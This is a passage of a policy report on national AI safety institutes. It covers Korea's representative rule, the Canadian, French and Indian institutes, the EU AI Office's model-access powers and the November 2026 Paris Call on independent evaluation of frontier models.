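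The Toronto company could be fined up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, if it ignored the rule. A company that small would notice the fine, but for a company that only just meets the total-revenue threshold, the maximum is 0.003% of a year's revenue. That larger company would probably care more about its standing with the ministry than about the fine.

The ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year from January 2026, during which it will generally not investigate or fine companies unless there is serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. There seems to be no public list of companies that have appointed a representative, and with penalties on hold it is hard to tell who has complied.

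The rule may also not apply to the most important frontier model developers. OpenAI has a Korean arm, and Anthropic opened a Seoul office on 17 June 2026. If those offices count as the American companies' own places of business, the companies need no representative, whatever their revenue. The rule would then mainly apply to companies like the one in Toronto, which have many Korean users but no one in Korea for the ministry to contact.

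### Whether the law gives the state access to a model

The Act's safety duties for the largest models depend on different criteria. They apply if a system was trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, uses state-of-the-art technology and could broadly affect fundamental rights. The operator must identify, assess and reduce the risks and have a system for managing them. The Toronto company would need a representative, but it would have none of these duties if its chatbot ran on a small model. A laboratory with a Korean office could have the duties for an enormous model without needing a representative.

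According to Park, no model fell under the threshold rule in June 2026, but the government needs developers' cooperation to check how much computing power they used. It is therefore hard to know whether the models are outside the rule or the government lacks the figures.

When a company falls under both rules, its representative gives the ministry the results of its safety work. Officials might learn that the company had tested whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, and how it responded to the results, but they could not query the model themselves. The ministry can also investigate suspected violations of the Act and order a company to stop or correct them, but the Act does not require companies to submit models for testing before release. Money Today reports that Korea has no legal or institutional channel for inspecting models in advance, and that the ministry did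 not answer when asked whether it would create one.

The representative could still help after an accident. The director wants foreign companies to report accidents that harm Korean users and to cooperate with investigations, including by handing over logs of an AI agent's instructions and actions. A contact in Korea would make such requests easier to deliver, though the procedure is only a proposal.

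### Too weak and too burdensome

Members of parliament began trying to amend the Act within months, introducing nine bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (Ahn [안세준], 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and nine colleagues argue that the Act has only general provisions on high-impact AI and too little on models that threaten national security. Their bill would let the state designate and manage such models. Another bill, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party and 11 others, would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do.

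Other bills respond to complaints from industry, mostly about the duty to label AI-generated content. One would exempt simple edits such as colour correction. Another would split the duty between developers, who would add a machine-readable mark, and service providers, who would add a visible one.

The two complaints concern different parts of the Act. The labelling rules affect a great many ordinary products, while the rules on the largest models had not yet applied to any model by June. Parliament could therefore relax the labelling rules and tighten those on the largest models without contradiction. Of the bills Ahn describes, Kim Sung-won's comes closest to addressing the institute's problem, because a power to manage designated models could include a duty to let evaluators use them.

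The ministry defends what it calls "minimum regulation". It offers companies a help desk and the grace period, and planned a task force to keep the Act and its guidelines under review from February 2026. These measures are a reasonable response to companies' worries about paperwork, but they don't help evaluators who need access to a model before its public release.

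## Canada, France and India: institutes that work through existing bodies

Korea put its institute inside one laboratory and gave it a small technical team. Canada, France and India each set up a small central office or steering group and left most of the work to existing research organisations, agencies, universities and firms. These institutes were quick and cheap to start, but none of them began with a team whose main job was to test new American models.

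### Canada: a research programme with testing in its mandate

Canada launched its institute on 12 November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) describes an office in the federal innovation department that oversees the research agenda and works with partners abroad. CIFAR, a research organisation based in Toronto, funds projects researchers propose. The National Research Council, the government's research body, runs projects the government chooses, on subjects such as cybersecurity.

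CIFAR's share is C$27 million, according to Brooks's *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024). That leaves C$23 million over five years for everything else.

The founding announcement lists testing systems among the institute's tasks, but it doesn't specify whose systems or at what stage. In *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2024), an anonymous official said that Ottawa was still working out which risks to check for and whether to try to assess systems before their release.

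Two years later the government does not seem to have announced a decision. The institute's web page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada), mentions joint testing with foreign counterparts and guidance for developers and users, but not pre-deployment tests or access to foreign models. The OECD's *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026) describes a body established to evaluate advanced models for safety risks. This description matches the institute's mandate more closely than its work so far.

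Most of that record is research. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing to help the minister answer questions in parliament, reports 13 projects under the National Research Council, including work on deepfake detection, autonomous AI agents and benchmarks for AI models. The institute, through CIFAR, announced ten grants for risky but promising ideas in June 2025 and two longer projects that November. One longer project deals with AI-generated material in the justice system, where a court may have to decide whether a recording is genuine. The other is meant to reduce models' bias against speakers of minority dialects.

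The institute also leads the international network's research on AI-generated content, together with Australia. In July 2026, it published advice on what evaluators should disclose about their tests.

The only developer agreement in the 2025 briefing is with Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models. It gives the institute practice in working with a developer, but doesn't let it see what OpenAI or Anthropic is about to release. Cohere was lukewarm about extensive testing. Its head of government affairs, Melika Carroll, told Hemmadi that startups have to spend time and money on tests and would be more willing to take part if the tests covered things customers care about, such as privacy and bias. She also wanted governments to recognise one another's assessments. The largest developers had already pushed for institutes to collaborate so that companies would not have to submit to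 testing by every institute.

The main outside criticism concerned the institute's priorities. A month after the launch, da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024) argued in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* that the institute should concentrate on the most severe global risks, such as people losing control of advanced AI. They also wanted it to fund research on governance, including who should decide whether a company may develop a system with dangerous capabilities. They reasoned that Canada probably won't be home to the next OpenAI, because the next generation of systems may cost tens of billions of dollars to develop, but that it could still lead in evaluation, verification and smaller systems that are safe by design.

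CIFAR's Elissa Strome had partly answered this at the launch. She told Hemmadi that bias and disinformation needed urgent work, though the institute "can't ignore" existential risks. The projects since then mostly follow that order, with exceptions such as the agent research and a $1 million partnership with the British institute on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The critics still seem largely right about frontier models. C$10 million a year could have paid for a small evaluation team, as Korea's six evaluators show, so Canada's priorities explain the lack of one at least as much as a shortage of money does.

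Canada has moved closer to relying on Britain. On 13 October 2026 the two governments renewed their partnership on AI security. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) describes the partnership as combining Canada's strengths in research with Britain's expertise in testing. The governments agreed to exchange information regularly on frontier capabilities and risks. Sensitive reports can go through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

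Canadian officials may therefore hear more about unreleased models than officials in Paris or Delhi. But they will hear it second-hand, and the two governments are only "exploring" coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. A wider arrangement is further off. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that in September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said only that he had talked to international counterparts about setting up an AI safety organisation.

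### France: four expert bodies under a security secretariat

The French government announced its institute on 31 January 2025, shortly before it hosted the Paris AI Action Summit. The Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle, or INESIA, brings together four public bodies:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
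- LNE, a measurement and testing laboratory
- PEReN, a group of data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms

The prime minister's defence and security secretariat leads France's institute with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. The institute has no legal personality, so it can't employ anyone or sign a contract in its own name. If OpenAI offered France an agreement like the one it signed with Korea's institute, a ministry or one of the French institute's four members would have to sign it.

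Testing is more central to the French mandate than to the Canadian one. The French institute is meant to analyse systemic risks to national security, support the regulation of AI, and evaluate the performance and reliability of models. Its four members are well suited to this work. For example, if the institute wanted to test whether a model could help someone attack a hospital's network, ANSSI could supply realistic attacks, Inria could design the experiment, and LNE could check that another laboratory would get the same result. But no foreign developer promised the institute early access to its models as part of the mandate.

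By summer 2026 the institute had contributed a hacking benchmark and other tasks to the network's joint tests, and had written a paper on what to test first when resources are short. Its members were also building their own capacity. In August, La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reported that ANSSI faced heavy demand to assess systems containing AI and was seeking an outside review of its approach to future evaluations. The review is a sensible precaution, but it suggests that the agency was still settling its methods more than eighteen months after the institute began. Inria then launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026).

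France's national institute released a first set of its work on 7 December 2026, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). The article presents safety expertise as a way for France to gain influence in AI, though the country is far behind the United States and China in building models.

### What the EU's AI Office can do that France cannot

France has less need than Japan or Korea to obtain powers over foreign developers, because the European Union already has them. The European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of Korea's threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious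 incidents.

The AI Office can request documents from the developer. If it still can't tell whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It can require access to the model through a programming interface or to the source code. The Commission can then tell the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developers' duties began to apply in August 2025 and the enforcement powers a year later.

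Suppose a French company sells software that uses an American model to rank job applicants. French authorities can investigate the software, but if the model's developer won't give them information they need about the model, they have to go through the AI Office. INESIA can help with methods or specialists, but it has no power of its own to make the developer give French evaluators access to the model.

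Even the AI Office does not license models or approve them before release, and its powers are much stronger once they reach the market. Levy (2026), in *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act*, reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI within the framework of the Act. This report comes from a single small news site and needs confirmation. If it is correct, France may be able to learn about American models through Brussels as well as through London.

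### India: tools for Indian languages and conditions

India announced its institute on 30 January 2025, a day before France. The institute belongs to the "Safe and Trusted AI" pillar of the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme that also funds computing power, datasets and Indian-built models. A central hub coordinates the work, and universities, companies and other partners carry it out.

The pillar is a very small part of the mission. In March 2024 the cabinet approved about 10,370 crore rupees (roughly $1.25 billion) for the mission over five years, of which the pillar was to receive about 20 crore ($2.5 million). Canada's institute started with about fourteen times the pillar's allotment.

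The Indian mandate concentrates on tools, as the funded projects show. The mission chose eight of them in 2024, before the institute existed. The National Institute of Technology in Raipur took on bias in healthcare systems, and the non-profit CivicDataLab took on an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms. Others cover privacy, making models forget particular data, and a testing framework for language models. In October 2025 the mission added five more. Three detect deepfakes, including one at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur that aims to catch cloned voices in real time. Another examines gender bias in language models that give farming advice, and the fifth is a tool for testing how well language models resist attack.

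There is a strong argument for building such tools in India. To test a loan-scoring model for bias, an auditor might submit pairs of applications that differ only in surname and compare the scores. Indian surnames often indicate caste, so the auditor needs names that an American test of racial bias would not contain. Similarly, a voice-clone detector trained on clear English recordings may miss a scammer's cloned voice speaking a mixture of Hindi and English on a bad line.

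India's absence from the international network widens the gap. Canada contributed Telugu to the network's multilingual tests, although about 80 million people in India speak it as their first language. Canadian speakers can judge whether an answer in Telugu is acceptable, but they are less likely than speakers in India to know which frauds are common in Hyderabad.

These tools would be useful whichever company built the model. A bank that can recognise a cloned voice doesn't need to know which system produced it. But the projects were not designed to find out quickly what a new frontier model can do. The tool for testing resistance to attack comes closest, and evaluators could use it on a foreign model through the public interface, though only after the model's release.

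The electronics ministry's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 gave India's institute a larger formal role, making it the main source of technical advice on safety. Its tasks include research, risk assessment and developing testing methods. The guidelines rely on existing laws and voluntary measures and do not require developers to hand over a model.

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Indian and foreign developers voluntarily committed to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to strengthen evaluation across languages and cultures. The second commitment fits India's argument well, but it leaves testing to developers and does not give the Indian institute early access.

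### What existing bodies gain and lose

All three institutes started quickly. France had a hacking benchmark ready for a joint exercise that the network presented within two weeks of the French institute's founding. This was possible only because French experts had started earlier. Canada announced its first ten research grants seven months after its launch, and India could build on eight projects already under way.

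Expertise is probably the larger benefit. Japan's institute has struggled to recruit on civil-service pay, whereas ANSSI, Inria and the Canadian research institutes already employ people who understand cyberattacks or machine learning. A government can also use these people part-time, which makes sense if it needs a specialist in voice cloning for one project and one in robotics for the next.

Working through existing bodies is a disadvantage when work arrives at short notice. If an American developer offered a government ten days with an unreleased model, starting on Monday, a standing team would have its test software ready and could begin that morning. Canada's office would have to find researchers who could put aside their grant-funded projects. The French secretariat would need to settle which body signs the confidentiality terms and whose computers to use. India's hub might have to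 call a university whose contract is for a deepfake detector. These arrangements could take up half of the ten days.

Confidentiality is a further difficulty, as it is for Japan's institute, whose member bodies each have their own rules for handling information.

This may matter little while nobody is offering the ten days, which is a reasonable defence of what the three governments did at the start. But a developer also has less reason to make the offer if it doubts that the recipient could use it. A dozen people on permanent loan from the existing bodies, with one set of confidentiality rules and software they have already tried on public models, would remove most of the delay without a large new agency.

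### The Paris Call and outside testing

Canada and France signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron. In September, Canada's prime minister had signed a similar call at the United Nations for control of frontier models, but France had not, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies, and says it is open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. Both lists include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere, but not India or Korea.

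The developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators where this is appropriate and proportionate to the risk, with the added qualification "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives early access to the British institute but not the Canadian one could therefore keep this promise without changing its practice. The declaration sets no deadline for giving evaluators a model and doesn't specify who decides whether a test is appropriate.

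Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, and points out that it contains no shared risk limits. The criticism is fair on access to models.

Another provision may be more useful to countries that rely on their partners. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test results and red-teaming methods. If Britain regularly published its findings this way, evaluators in Ottawa and Paris could compare them with their own without asking for a private briefing. But the British government says little in public about the models it is testing, and it could call many of its findings sensitive.

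Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign the declaration, according to Stanciuc. It therefore places no obligation on the US government, which can still restrict foreign access to American models.
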